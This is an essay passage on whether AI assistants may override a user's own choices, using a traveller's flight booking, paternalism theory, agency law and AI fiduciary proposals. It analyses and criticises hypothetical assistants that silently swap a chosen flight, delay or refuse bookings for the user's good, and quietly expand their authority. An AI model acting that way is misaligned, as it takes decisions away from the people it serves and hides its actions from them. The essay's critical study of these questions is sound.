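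Kirby also asks whether the person must believe that the authority meets these conditions, and finds support for both answers in Raz's writings. In the 2006 article, Raz says that an authority must be knowable to its subjects, and that people who follow one remain self-reliant because their own judgment led them to it, as it leads them to take advice or use a technical device. Elsewhere Raz holds that a government can have authority over people who reject it, such as Nazis, who are part of the reason for having a government. Kirby argues that Raz has to choose. The choice is easier for assistants than for governments, because society has to govern people who deny its authority, but nobody has to manage a traveller's day for them. Little is lost, then, by requiring that the traveller accept the arrangement.

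In any case, Raz's theory would not support silent substitution, because it concerns directives that someone tries to follow. An assistant that secretly books the 8:30 has given the traveller no directive. At most, the theory would entitle the assistant to tell the traveller which plane to take and to expect them to listen.

Some critics reject Raz's whole approach. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* states the objection in its title, and the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that Raz's test finds authority where none exists. A dietitian doesn't gain the right to order someone to put down the cake just because following the order would improve their health. The objection seems right about assistants. Raz gives consent only a marginal role in justifying authority, but consent provides most of the justification for an assistant's authority. A traveller who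 says "book whatever gets me there rested" has let the assistant choose the flight. If the traveller names a flight instead, the choice remains theirs, however good the assistant's judgment is.

### Mill's bridge

Most people would call an override paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, defines it as interference with another person, against their will, defended or motivated by the claim that they will be better off or protected from harm. Dworkin has also given three conditions for paternalism: an act or omission interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, they have not consented, and the only reason for it is to promote their welfare, interests, values or good.

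John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of such interference, allowed an exception. In *On Liberty* (1859), he says that if someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them, anyone may seize them and turn them back. This doesn't really infringe their liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and they do not desire to fall into the river. Mill's exception is close to the case for overriding, since it stops a person's action for the sake of what that person wants. But if the bridge is merely dangerous, and not certain to collapse, Mill says that only the person crossing can judge whether their reason for crossing justifies the risk, so others should warn them but not stop them.

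The example is now the standard way to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. In an earlier version of Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person at the bridge speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold them back only to find out whether they know about the danger. If they do know and want to go on, even to commit suicide, the soft paternalist lets them pass. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop them anyway.

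The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism by whether the person's choice is voluntary. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not substantially voluntary, or for long enough to check whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits interference with voluntary choices. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* calls the soft kind morally uncontroversial, but that depends on what counts as voluntary. The traveller asked for the 6 a.m. late at night, tired, just after a client had rung. If that were enough to make a request involuntary, many ordinary evening decisions could be overridden. Feinberg required more evidence of voluntariness when the harm is grave or irreversible, and one short night's sleep is neither.

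Mill's bystander at the bridge has no time to speak, and the encyclopedia's has no language in common with the person crossing. An assistant is rarely in either position. In the middle of a conversation, it can ask whether the traveller knows about the 8:30, and when it can ask, the soft paternalist no longer has a reason to hold anyone back.

Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with people's means from interfering with their ends. Someone who jumps out of a window believing that they will float to the ground has made a mistake about means, and we may restrain them. If they jump because they think it important to be spontaneous, their mistake, if it is one, is about ends, and on the more cautious view we may not. A traveller who takes the 6 a.m. flight because they wrongly believe no other gets there in time has also made a mistake about means. But most decisions trade one end against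 another, and an assistant with a value model can easily describe such a trade as a mistake about means. It might reason that the traveller wants to be a good parent, that this flight is a poor way of being one, and that booking the 8:30 only corrects the means. By that reasoning it could override almost any choice between work and family while claiming to respect every end the person has.

### Overriding people in the name of their own values

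An assistant that overrides a traveller's request by booking the 8:30 acts on the traveller's own reasons, whereas a classic paternalist imposes a doctor's idea of health or a government's idea of virtue. Whether this makes the override less paternalistic depends on the definition of paternalism. A later version of Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends choosing a definition to suit the problem. One might use one definition for doctors and patients and another for bans on unhealthy food. Because an assistant seldom forces anyone to do anything, a definition suited to assistants needs to cover acts that don't involve force.

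The override still meets Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, because the traveller has not agreed to the change and the conditions cover acts meant to promote someone's values as well as their welfare. The traveller's resolution to be home for breakfast doesn't authorise anyone else to enforce it, so the assistant can't defend the override by saying it is acting with the traveller's will. *Internal and External Paternalism* also classes overrides that appeal to a person's own standards as paternalism, and counts manipulation as a form of interference.

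Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism fits the assistant most closely. As Groll reports it, a paternalist need not be concerned with the other person's welfare. It is enough to act on the thought that one knows better than that person, or "may better implement", what they have the authority to do themselves. A traveller, for example, has the authority to choose their own flights. An assistant that claims only to carry out the traveller's values more effectively than they do still fits Shiffrin's description of a paternalist almost word for word, so appealing to those values is no defence.

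Jonathan Quong calls an act paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's welfare, interests or values and is motivated by a negative judgment about their ability to do this for themselves, assuming they have the relevant information. Sládeček gives the example of a parent who wants a child to eat healthy food. Whether the parent uses force, offers rewards or simply keeps junk food out of the house, the act is paternalistic because the parent believes the child can't reason or decide well enough alone. So an assistant acts paternalistically if it books the 8:30 because it thinks the traveller gives in to clients. If it books the 8:30 because a fare is about to expire and the traveller hasn't seen the new timetable, it probably isn't being paternalistic, since it doubts only their information. The booking may still be wrong if the assistant could have messaged them.

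Shiffrin and Quong both consider why someone acts when deciding whether an act is paternalistic. It is debatable whether a program has motives, but its developers do. If they write a rule that makes dawn flights harder to book after 10 p.m., the rule reflects their judgment about the people who book them at that hour.

Groll's definition is the broadest. A person acts paternalistically if they act for someone's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive. That covers booking the 8:30 based on the traveller's values, and also booking the 6 a.m. because the request happened to score highest. It also covers many innocent acts, such as a surrogate's decision for Carl, so an act can be paternalistic in this sense without being wrong.

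Groll compares two company owners who ban trans fats from the staff cafeteria. Eleanor surveys her employees and finds that they all oppose a ban, though without very good reasons. She imposes one anyway, purely for their good. Zella imposes one because her employees have petitioned for it and persuaded her that it would be good for them. Neither owner thinks she needs permission, but only Eleanor seems to do anything wrong. Groll's explanation is that she acts partly because she expects her employees to judge badly, although they are capable of judging well. If she had acted to cut her health-care costs instead, she would not have been paternalistic.

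The comparison explains why an assistant can choose an evening return flight with the traveller's breakfasts in mind, without asking, when the traveller hasn't specified a return. Like Zella, the assistant isn't disputing the person's judgment, as it would be if it replaced the 6 a.m. flight they chose.

But Groll admits that the Eleanors of the world are often right. People do make bad choices, and others can often see them coming. Groll calls why interfering is still wrong in such cases "a hard question", and answering it requires an account of what makes autonomy valuable. Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* observes that much of the recent literature starts from anti-paternalism as the status quo, and it is fair to ask what supports that starting point.

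In the essay *Paternalism*, which is separate from the encyclopedia entry, Dworkin finds two reasons in Mill for respecting a person's decision. One is that interference usually does more harm than good. This creates only a presumption against interfering, which gives way when a helper plainly does know better. The other is that free choice has an absolute value, which gives stronger protection but still permits some paternalism. For example, Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose their freedom.

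Nobody loses their freedom by taking an early flight, so for an assistant both answers support deferring to the traveller. The argument from harm is stronger than usual, because the assistant will mostly be tempted to override people when it disagrees with them, which is when it is less accurate, and because it could easily have spoken up instead. When the assistant is right and the traveller has heard its argument, the remaining reason to defer is Raz's idea that some decisions are valuable partly because people make them themselves. Someone who gives that idea no weight will find the case for deference weaker here, but they still have to explain why one missed breakfast was bad enough to justify an override.

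### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accept the label of paternalism but try to make it less objectionable. In *Nudge* (2008), they propose influencing people's choices to make them better off "as judged by themselves", without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, places this "libertarian paternalism" between two other camps. Coercive paternalists think the evidence of human irrationality strengthens the case for mandates and bans, while antipaternalists think it justifies far less. Sunstein's freedom-preserving measures include warnings, reminders and automatic enrolment, such as placing people in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Groll doubts that the word "paternalism" should be used so broadly.

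The standard sounds like a description of a good value model and has the same difficulty, which is that people judge a choice differently before, during and after making it. A traveller who takes the 8:30 flight may be glad because breakfast was fun, and one who takes the 6 a.m. may be just as glad because the client signed. If the traveller has no stable underlying preference, as Infante and colleagues argue is the case for many choices, they will approve of whichever flight the nudge led them to take.

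Sunstein conceded part of this in a 2018 reply to Robert Sugden, one of those critics, by sorting nudges into three groups. Some help people satisfy preferences they clearly already had, and some help them overcome a lack of self-control. In the third group, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer, so the standard doesn't identify a best choice. The concession is sensible, but the self-control cases are harder than it suggests. Before helping a traveller overcome their weakness for clients, an assistant needs evidence that the traveller regards it as a weakness. Sugden doubts that people who break their resolutions generally regard doing so as a weakness.

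Critics also object that nudges work by exploiting inattention. Many employees stay in the pension scheme without deciding to, because they never get round to leaving it. Thaler and Sunstein reply that some arrangement is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and if customers will be influenced either way, it may as well be in a direction they would approve of. That is a good reply when nobody has chosen yet. An assistant asked for "something on Tuesday morning" has to list the flights in some order, and it might reasonably put the 8:30 first. But if the traveller has already asked for the 6 a.m., the assistant doesn't need a default.

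A cafeteria manager also has no practical way to ask eight hundred customers what each of them would approve of on reflection, so "as judged by themselves" can only mean "as we predict they would judge". An assistant deals with one person at a time, so it can ask. If it relies on a prediction instead of asking, it no longer has the excuse that made nudging reasonable in the cafeteria.

### Warning, delay, default and refusal

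The table applies the four accounts to things an assistant might do for the traveller's own good after they have asked for the 6 a.m. It shows whether each act would be paternalistic under each account.

| What the assistant does | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong | Groll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns once, then books the 6 a.m. | No | No | Only if it doubts their ability to weigh what they know | No |
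| Holds the booking until morning | Yes, unless they agreed to this | Yes | Yes, if it distrusts their judgment at night | Yes |
| Selects the 8:30, with a button to switch | Arguable, since both flights stay available | Yes | Yes, if it thinks they chose badly | Yes |
| Refuses to book the 6 a.m. | Only if they can't easily book it elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if it thinks they chose badly | Yes |

Warning the traveller once about the short night is the easiest to defend. A fourth warning gives the traveller no new information and can only serve as pressure, so Shiffrin and Quong would have reason to object to it even though the assistant eventually books the flight.

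Delay has the best claim to be soft paternalism, since its purpose may be to find out whether the traveller really means the request. But the assistant can usually find that out by asking one question, and once the traveller answers, waiting is no longer justified. If the airline sells the last seat overnight, the delay has the same effect as a refusal, except that the traveller didn't know to look elsewhere.

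Pre-selecting the 8:30 makes the traveller repeat a choice they have already made. They can switch back with one tap, but if they trust the assistant to have followed instructions, they may confirm without reading. Labelling the change clearly ("You asked for the 6 a.m.; this is the 8:30") removes the deception and most of the risk. It also makes the default rather pointless, since the assistant could book the 6 a.m. and mention the 8:30 in the same message.

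An assistant that openly refuses to buy the ticket does not override the traveller's decision, but if it refuses because the traveller ought to sleep, it acts paternalistically on three of the four accounts. It does so on Dworkin's account too when it controls the only way to buy a ticket. Shiffrin argues, and Groll agrees, that people who refuse to take part in something on grounds of conscience are not being paternalistic, because they are deciding about their own conduct. For example, a travel agent who won't sell short-haul flights because of the climate also leaves the traveller without a ticket, but does not judge how the traveller runs their life.

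## What agents, lawyers and doctors owe the people they serve

Secretaries, lawyers and doctors also learn what the people they serve care about, and sometimes think those people are choosing badly. Courts and professional bodies have had to decide what someone in that position may do. The most general rules come from agency law, which covers anyone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. In the United States, the leading summary of these rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006). It isn't a statute, but courts give it great weight.

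Under § 2.02 of the Restatement (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency*), an agent may do what the principal has asked for or implied, along with anything necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The agent's authority depends on what the principal wants, "as the agent reasonably understands" it when deciding how to act. If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in an unusual sense, the agent must use that meaning. Otherwise, the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances and the agent's duty of loyalty.

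Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games console. In a less obvious case, set as an exercise in Open Casebook, Anne manages a photographer's business and has permission to endorse and deposit cheques. She believes, correctly, that she may not commit the photographer to anything else. A magazine sends a cheque with a line on the back stating that endorsement releases the magazine from all claims. The natural answer under § 2.02 is that Anne has no authority to give up the claims, even though endorsing cheques is her job. An assistant booking a flight faces the same problem when the airline's form has a pre-ticked box that would enrol the traveller in a credit card.

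Under Section 2.02, agents should therefore use what they know about a principal's aims, but only to work out what the principal wants done. An agent who has decided what would be good for the principal still has to work out what the principal wants.

### "Buy no more horses"

Even a short order can require a good deal of judgment. Suppose the owner of a menagerie tells an agent, "Buy no more horses."

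Then one of the horses dies. Buying another would leave the menagerie with no more horses than it had when the owner gave the order, so a replacement might be consistent with the order, depending on the reason for it. An owner who had run out of stalls would probably want the replacement, while one who had run out of money would not. The agent can act on the reason if they know it, and should ask if they don't. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law sometimes requires agents to seek clarification.

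A bargain is a weaker reason for an agent to disobey an order not to buy horses. Suppose a circus closes and offers a fine mare at half price. The agent may feel sure that the owner would be delighted, but the order matters most when the offer is attractive, since few agents would need an order to turn down a bad horse at a high price. Unless the agent has a particular reason to think that the owner had only ordinary prices in mind, the agent should report the offer and let the owner decide. Agents have a duty to pass on facts that they know the principal would want.

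Another agent understands that the owner wants no horses at any price, but thinks this is a mistake because visitors come to see horses. The owner's meaning is clear, so interpretation can't help this agent. Section 8.09 requires agents to stay within their authority and to comply with "all lawful instructions" about what they do for the principal, with no exception for unwise ones. The agent can argue, and can resign if that fails, but can't buy the horse. If agents could disregard this order by claiming that the owner really wants a successful menagerie and expressed this badly, they could disregard any order.

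An agent can also obey the order to the letter and still betray the owner. If the owner was worried about the cost of feed, an agent who buys six donkeys has bought no horses but has made the problem worse. An agent who buys zebras from a cousin at an inflated price does even worse. Kolt quotes the law professor Deborah DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter (its lead drafter) and who writes in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014) that agents may not "exploit gaps or arguable ambiguities" in their instructions to benefit themselves or a third party without the principal's consent. Given what the agent knows about the owner's purposes, replacing the dead horse may be allowed, but buying the donkeys is not.

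If the agent buys the mare anyway, the owner may still have to pay for her. If something the owner said or did led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, the seller can hold the owner to the sale. The agent must then compensate the owner for the loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a smaller example, in which an agent allowed to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery spends $150. If the agent had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent has to pay it. Human agents therefore have a reason to ask when in doubt. Software has no money to lose, so a similar rule for AI assistants would have to make a company pay.

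### Why present wishes govern

Agents have to follow what the principal wants when the agent acts. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that an agent extends the principal's power to deal with the world. An owner who went to the horse sale in person could change their mind on the way. If the agent had to follow the owner's earlier wishes, an owner who sent an agent would lose that freedom and be stuck with a purchase they no longer wanted.

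Principals can therefore issue new instructions or dismiss an agent at any time, even when doing so breaks a contract. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, observes that agency law may give more effect to changing preferences than other areas of law do. In the traveller's case, agency law would favour the request for the 6 a.m. flight over the resolution about sleep simply because the request came later.

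Under § 3.09, an agent's authority also ends, even if the principal has said nothing new, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. Suppose the traveller asks the assistant at eight in the evening to book the flight, and at nine the client emails to cancel the meeting. If the assistant sees the email before the traveller does, it should pass on the news and ask whether to book anyway. It should not buy the ticket based on the earlier request alone. It also should not drop the trip, since the traveller may have other reasons to go.

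A principal's conduct can widen an agent's authority in a similar way. Suppose that every spring the menagerie's owner has said "no more horses", the agent has bought one cheap horse anyway, and the owner has thanked them for it. The agent now has evidence that the owner means "none at full price". Because § 2.02 gives effect to the meaning the agent knows the principal intends, the agent may now have authority to buy a cheap horse.

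This works well between people who see each other every day. It is riskier with an AI assistant, because a traveller who doesn't object to a changed booking may not have noticed the change. An assistant that treated silence as approval could give itself a little more authority with every confirmation the traveller left unread. It would be safer to count a departure as approved only if the traveller knew about it and could easily have reversed it. A clear instruction, such as an owner's "and this time I mean it", should also end the habit at once.

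### Agents and trustees

Agents are one kind of *fiduciary*, a person in a position of trust who is legally bound to act loyally for someone else. DeMott contrasts agents with fiduciaries who substitute for a person and must act in that person's best interests. The standard example is a trustee, who holds property for the benefit of others and decides how to manage it without waiting for the beneficiaries' instructions, usually on terms set by whoever created the trust.

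If a 25-year-old asks for money from a trust to buy a sports car, a trustee with discretion over payments may refuse because the car would be bad for them. An agent looking after the same person's savings would have to hand the money over. A trust can also continue for decades after its creator dies, whereas an agent's authority ends when the agent learns of the principal's death, because an agent's job is to do what the principal currently wants. Separate rules apply when a principal loses capacity.

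An assistant that overrides the traveller because of its model of their values acts like a trustee nobody appointed. Sincere devotion to someone's cause doesn't make a person their agent, as the US Supreme Court held in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). After California's officials declined to defend a successful ballot measure against same-sex marriage on appeal, its sponsors sought to defend it as agents of the state. The Court rejected their claim to be agents, partly because they "answer to no one" and decided for themselves what to argue. Similarly, an assistant would not be acting as the traveller's agent if the traveller could not tell it to stop, even if it was right about everything they cared about.

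Some people might want an arrangement closer to a trust. A traveller could give an assistant a travel budget for the year and ask it not to consult them. In law, an "agent-trustee" combines the two roles, holding property as a trustee does but remaining subject to the control of the trust's creator or beneficiaries. The traveller's arrangement would be unobjectionable because they chose it and would keep similar control, since they could take the budget back whenever they liked.

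### Lawyers: objectives, means and candid advice

Lawyers are their clients' agents, but they usually know far more than their clients about how to get what the client wants. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, therefore divide decisions between lawyer and client. Under Rule 1.2, a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the representation and consult the client about the means. The client decides whether to settle a civil case. In a criminal case, the client decides whether to plead guilty, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. The lawyer may take any steps that the representation impliedly authorises, such as choosing which precedents to cite.

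According to the official commentary, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical and tactical questions, while lawyers usually defer to clients on how much to spend and on concern for others the case might hurt. The rule doesn't settle who prevails when they disagree about means. If they can't resolve the disagreement, the lawyer may be able to withdraw, and the client can dismiss the lawyer.

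A lawyer and client can disagree about whether something is an objective or a means. Robert McCoy, charged in Louisiana with three murders, insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy had killed the victims, hoping to save him from a death sentence. The jury sentenced him to death anyway. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because maintaining his innocence was an objective of the defence, and therefore McCoy's decision. The lawyer had treated staying alive as the objective and the plea of innocence as a bad means to it. That is a reasonable guess about most people's deep values, but as the majority pointed out, a defendant may care above all about not admitting to killing members of his family, or may prefer a small chance of going free over life in prison.

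A dawn flight is more obviously a means, since the traveller wants it to reach a client. But a lawyer's latitude over tactics is a weak basis for letting an assistant pick a different plane. Lawyers have that latitude because they understand litigation better than their clients do and because they owe duties of their own to the court. An assistant may know more than the traveller about timetables, but not about how much a morning at home matters to them. The general rule in § 8.09 is a better guide for flights because it covers instructions about means as well as ends.

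Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgment and advise candidly, and it lets the lawyer raise moral, economic and social considerations as well as legal ones. The commentary adds that a lawyer should not hold back because the client will dislike the advice. Under the same commentary, lawyers generally don't have to advise until the client asks, though they may have to speak up when the client is heading for serious legal trouble. They ordinarily have no duty to give advice that the client has said they don't want.

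An assistant could do much the same. It would tell the traveller that the 6 a.m. flight falls on the child's birthday, even if the traveller would rather not hear it. It would not comment on every short night, and it would stop raising the subject if the traveller asked it to. Rule 2.1 lets a lawyer raise a client's deep values, and Rule 1.2 leaves the decision to the client.

### Doctors: helping people find out what they want

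The rules for agents and lawyers mostly assume that the principal has objectives and can state them. Patients facing a serious illness often can't, because they have never had to consider the question. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), by Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel, distinguishes four ways a doctor might respond. The last column applies each model to the flight.

| Model | The patient's values | What the doctor does | What a travel assistant would do |
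|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | The doctor can tell what is best without much help from the patient | Picks the treatment and encourages the patient to agree | Press for the 8:30 because sleep matters |
| Informative | The patient already knows them and lacks only facts | Explains the options and carries out the patient's choice | List the departures and book the one the traveller picks |
| Interpretive | The patient is unsure of them, or they conflict | Helps the patient work them out and see which treatment fits | Ask what is at stake on Tuesday and suggest which flight suits the answer |
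| Deliberative | The patient may revise them after discussion | Argues for the health-related values most worth having | Argue that the traveller ought to put family first |

The Emanuels illustrate the models with a 43-year-old woman who has breast cancer, is recently divorced and has gone back to work to support herself. An informative doctor would describe the treatments and their risks and leave her to choose. An interpretive doctor would talk with her about her life and try to put her wishes into words. In their example, the doctor suggests that she wants to fight the cancer but also needs to keep a healthy self-image and have time away from the hospital. Those wishes seem to fit removing the lump and having radiation, but not months of chemotherapy, whose benefit in her case was smaller and more disputed at the time. The doctor then asks whether this is what she means.

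The interpretive doctor uses a value model openly. The patient hears what the doctor thinks she cares about and can say that it is wrong. This also suits a patient whose values are not fully formed, because she may be settling what matters to her as she answers. An informative doctor would help such a patient very little, since she would have the survival figures but still not know how to weigh them against a year of her life.

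The Emanuels saw a danger in this model too. Doctors who are short of time or poor at interpreting people may impose their own values while appearing to express the patient's, and a frightened patient may accept them. An AI assistant has plenty of time, but the danger is otherwise at least as great, because a tired traveller who reads a fluent paragraph about what they "really" want may well agree with it. The assistant can reduce the risk by offering more than one reading. For example, it might say that the traveller seems torn between being reliable for clients and being at home in the mornings, and ask which matters more this week, rather than tell them they are a family person at heart.

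The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model as an ideal. They thought that autonomy involves reflecting critically on one's values, and that a good doctor should try to persuade patients, without coercing them, to care about their health in the right way. This is plausible for doctors, because patients expect them to have views about health. A general-purpose assistant has no such subject, and someone who asks it for a plane ticket has not asked how to be a better parent. The Emanuels also accepted that different circumstances call for different models, and allowed even the paternalistic one in emergencies when waiting for consent could cause irreversible harm. An assistant can also vary its approach. It can interpret the traveller's values when they ask for help deciding, and just inform them when they have already made up their mind.

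### Fiduciary duties for AI assistants

Several scholars have proposed making AI assistants, or the companies behind them, fiduciaries. Under current US law, the software itself does not qualify as an agent. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Programs are "at present" treated as tools of the people who use them, according to the same comment, which leaves room for change. Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents raise, without claiming it already applies to them.

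Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duties on the developer. Developers control how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, and users can't check whether developers use that control in users' interests. But employers also have great power over their staff without being their fiduciaries, so Lange also requires an undertaking to act for the user. Lange argues that a developer gives one, whatever the terms of service say, by designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user, which invites people to rely on it. The undertaking is strongest for companion apps. On Lange's account, it also covers a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, customised and trusted with personal information, but not necessarily a model that people download and run themselves.

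In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) similarly argues that chatbots designed to come across as human advisers should carry an adviser's responsibilities, and accepts that the companies might bear them. A human agent, like the menagerie owner's, both hears the order and owes the loyalty. Under either proposal, the assistant would receive the traveller's request, but the duty would fall on a company that has never heard of the traveller. The company can fulfil that duty only in advance, by building an assistant that treats its users properly.

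Lawmakers have shown little interest in a duty of loyalty so far. Public Citizen's tracker of US state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, had about eighty entries in May 2026. It labelled only one, a North Carolina bill introduced in 2025, as a "Duty of Loyalty" measure.

### Which duties transfer

The duty to stay within authority is probably the easiest to transfer. A developer can build in a spending limit and require approval above it. Riedl and Desai add that online payment systems already catch some mistakes, since a purchase above the customer's credit limit will fail and a bank can often reverse a charge the customer never authorised.

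The duty of confidentiality also transfers well. An agent may not use a principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes, and a value model consists largely of such information. A secretary who sold advertisers a description of the boss's family worries would breach the duty. The House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would impose a similar limit without using the language of loyalty. It would stop chatbot providers from using chat logs to target advertisements, and from using a personality profile "beyond what is necessary to fulfill an express request". On a natural reading, an assistant could use what it knows about the traveller to choose a return flight they had left open, but not to replace the flight they had named, because that would not fulfil the request.

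Disclosure is more difficult. A human agent must make reasonable efforts to tell the principal about material facts that the agent knows or should know. Kolt points out that scientists have not yet settled how to find out what an AI system knows and whether it reports this accurately. Companies can more easily disclose what they themselves know. Erickson says, for example, that a platform that takes money from payday lenders should say so when a user asks about small-business loans. Lange also wants developers to give notice, with reasons, before they change how an assistant behaves or what it remembers.

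Lange argues that the duty of care requires developers to look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice, such as growing dependence on a companion app, and that a developer who could detect such a pattern but doesn't look has already breached the duty. But Lange concedes that a duty to know this much about users is also a form of power over them. It would give a company knowledge that makes overriding users tempting.

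Enforcement is the hardest part of agency law to apply to AI assistants. The law keeps human agents honest partly by threatening their income and reputation, and Kolt doubts that either threat works on software. A fiduciary duty for assistants will therefore have little effect unless someone can sue a company for breaching it.

### Whether "best interests" invites paternalism

Erickson wants assistants to act in users' best interests, and cites doctors, lawyers and the guardians of children as fiduciaries who already do so. But a guardian may overrule a child, while a lawyer may not overrule a client who refuses to settle. An assistant modeled on guardians would have to refuse or replace many requests.

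Erickson recognises the danger and discusses a user who asks for tips on the best vape. Erickson thinks the assistant may answer, even though a strict duty to protect the user's health would seem to require a refusal. In Erickson's view, the assistant is an adviser who can warn about risks, not a moral authority, and should refuse only egregious requests, such as one for advice on self-harm. To tell the cases apart, Erickson suggests asking how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else.

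Whether a harm affects others clearly matters, since a person's authority over their own life doesn't extend to other people's. The remaining questions are all about how bad a choice is for the person making it. If the assistant considered nothing else, it would respect a decision only while the expected harm stayed below some threshold. Bob, the competent patient in Groll's example who refused a feeding tube, would then be given one anyway. Erickson's appeals to autonomy suggest that this isn't the intended result, but a duty of "best interests" alone wouldn't prevent it.

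Agency law does better because it ties the principal's benefit to the principal's instructions. Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and § 8.09 requires the agent to follow lawful instructions. DeMott connects the two by treating loyalty as the standard for interpreting and carrying out instructions, not as a licence to replace them. A law that borrowed from agency would therefore be much less paternalistic than one that borrowed from guardianship, even if both used the word "loyalty". Riedl and Desai blur this difference when they write that loyalty can be understood as maximising benefit to the principal above all else, a standard that would lead an assistant to book the 8:30.

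Lange addresses paternalism more directly, through the duty of good faith. In Lange's example, a developer changes an existing assistant to push back on requests more often, because the developer thinks this is better for users. The developer expects to lose engagement, so it isn't acting for profit, and it announces the change and its reasons beforehand. Lange thinks the developer still wrongs people who had set up the assistant to work differently, even if it is right about what is good for them, because they never authorised it to act on its own view of their good. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but chooses investments to suit their own ideology. To avoid this wrong, a developer should offer the new behaviour as a setting where it can, and otherwise meet a higher standard of justification.

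This is a strong argument against imposing changes on people, but it leaves a large gap. Lange holds that good faith constrains only later revisions, because people who start using an assistant accept it as designed. If a developer built an assistant that, from the first day, swapped dawn flights for later ones, it would not breach good faith, although it might breach candour if it hid the swaps. The travellers would be no better off than if the developer had added the swaps in an update. Agency law doesn't have this gap, since an agent's duty to follow lawful instructions applies from the start.

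### When the developer has rules of its own

A human agent may have interests that conflict with the principal's. An assistant's developer certainly has such interests, and it also trains its views about ethics and safety into the assistant. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy a phonograph for under $500. Two sellers offer identical models, and the assistant picks the more expensive one. In one version, the company running the assistant has told it to favour certain sellers. In another, the seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which matches the values the developer trained into the assistant. The user stays within budget either way and may never learn that a cheaper phonograph was available.

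Secret deals are the kind of conduct that agency law forbids most firmly. A human agent may not take a benefit from a third party through their position unless the principal consents, even if the principal loses nothing. Companies can give an AI assistant standing instructions that the user never sees and that outrank the user's own, as OpenAI's published rules allow. The user then can't cancel a preference set in those instructions by asking for the best price.

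In the animal-welfare case, the assistant serves the user well if they care about animals and would gladly pay a little more, because a value model is meant to find such matches. Otherwise, the user is unknowingly paying for the developer's good cause. If the assistant can't tell, it can show both prices and mention how the sellers differ.

Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train assistants to be loyal to the user except where this would break the law. That exception is too narrow, because many lawful requests would hurt other people. Human agents don't have to carry out such requests, because they can resign, but they may not stop work without saying so. DeMott treats silent abandonment as a breach of loyalty and cites the case of a death-row prisoner who missed an appeal deadline because his lawyers had dropped him without telling him. A developer's ethical rules are therefore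 compatible with loyalty if they lead an assistant to decline openly, but not if the assistant follows them while appearing to work for the user.

Commercial pressure can be harder to see than favouritism towards a seller. Lange argues that a developer has a conflict of interest whenever it tunes an assistant to keep people using it, because what holds their attention may not serve them. The conflict breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody suffers, just as a trustee breaches it by putting trust money into a venture they personally profit from, even if the venture succeeds. Fiduciaries must eliminate such a conflict if they can, and otherwise keep it from affecting their judgment. If they can do neither, they must give up the activity. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, but doubts that this is enough while developers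 train for engagement.

Under § 8.06, a principal can consent to a conflict. The agent must deal fairly and disclose the material facts, and the consent must cover a particular transaction or a type of transaction that the principal could expect. Clicking "accept" on general terms of service would hardly meet that standard. A travel service that takes commissions could meet it by naming the airlines that pay them and showing the cheapest comparable fare beside each recommendation. A developer that sets a rule to protect tired people from dawn flights could likewise tell travellers about it and let them switch it off. Travellers who left it on would then have chosen the protection themselves.

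## Past commitments, changed minds and lost capacity

On Sunday a traveller tells an assistant to refuse any request for a flight before 7 a.m., however good the excuse. On Monday night a client calls, and the traveller asks for a 6 a.m. flight. Agency law would favour the later request, but the traveller anticipated such a request and told the assistant in advance to refuse it. An assistant that has resolved to defer to the traveller still has to work out which instruction to follow.

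### Ulysses and patient P

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs them to let him go. Psychiatrists have borrowed the idea for the *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, in which someone who is well asks to be treated during a future episode of illness, even if they refuse treatment then.

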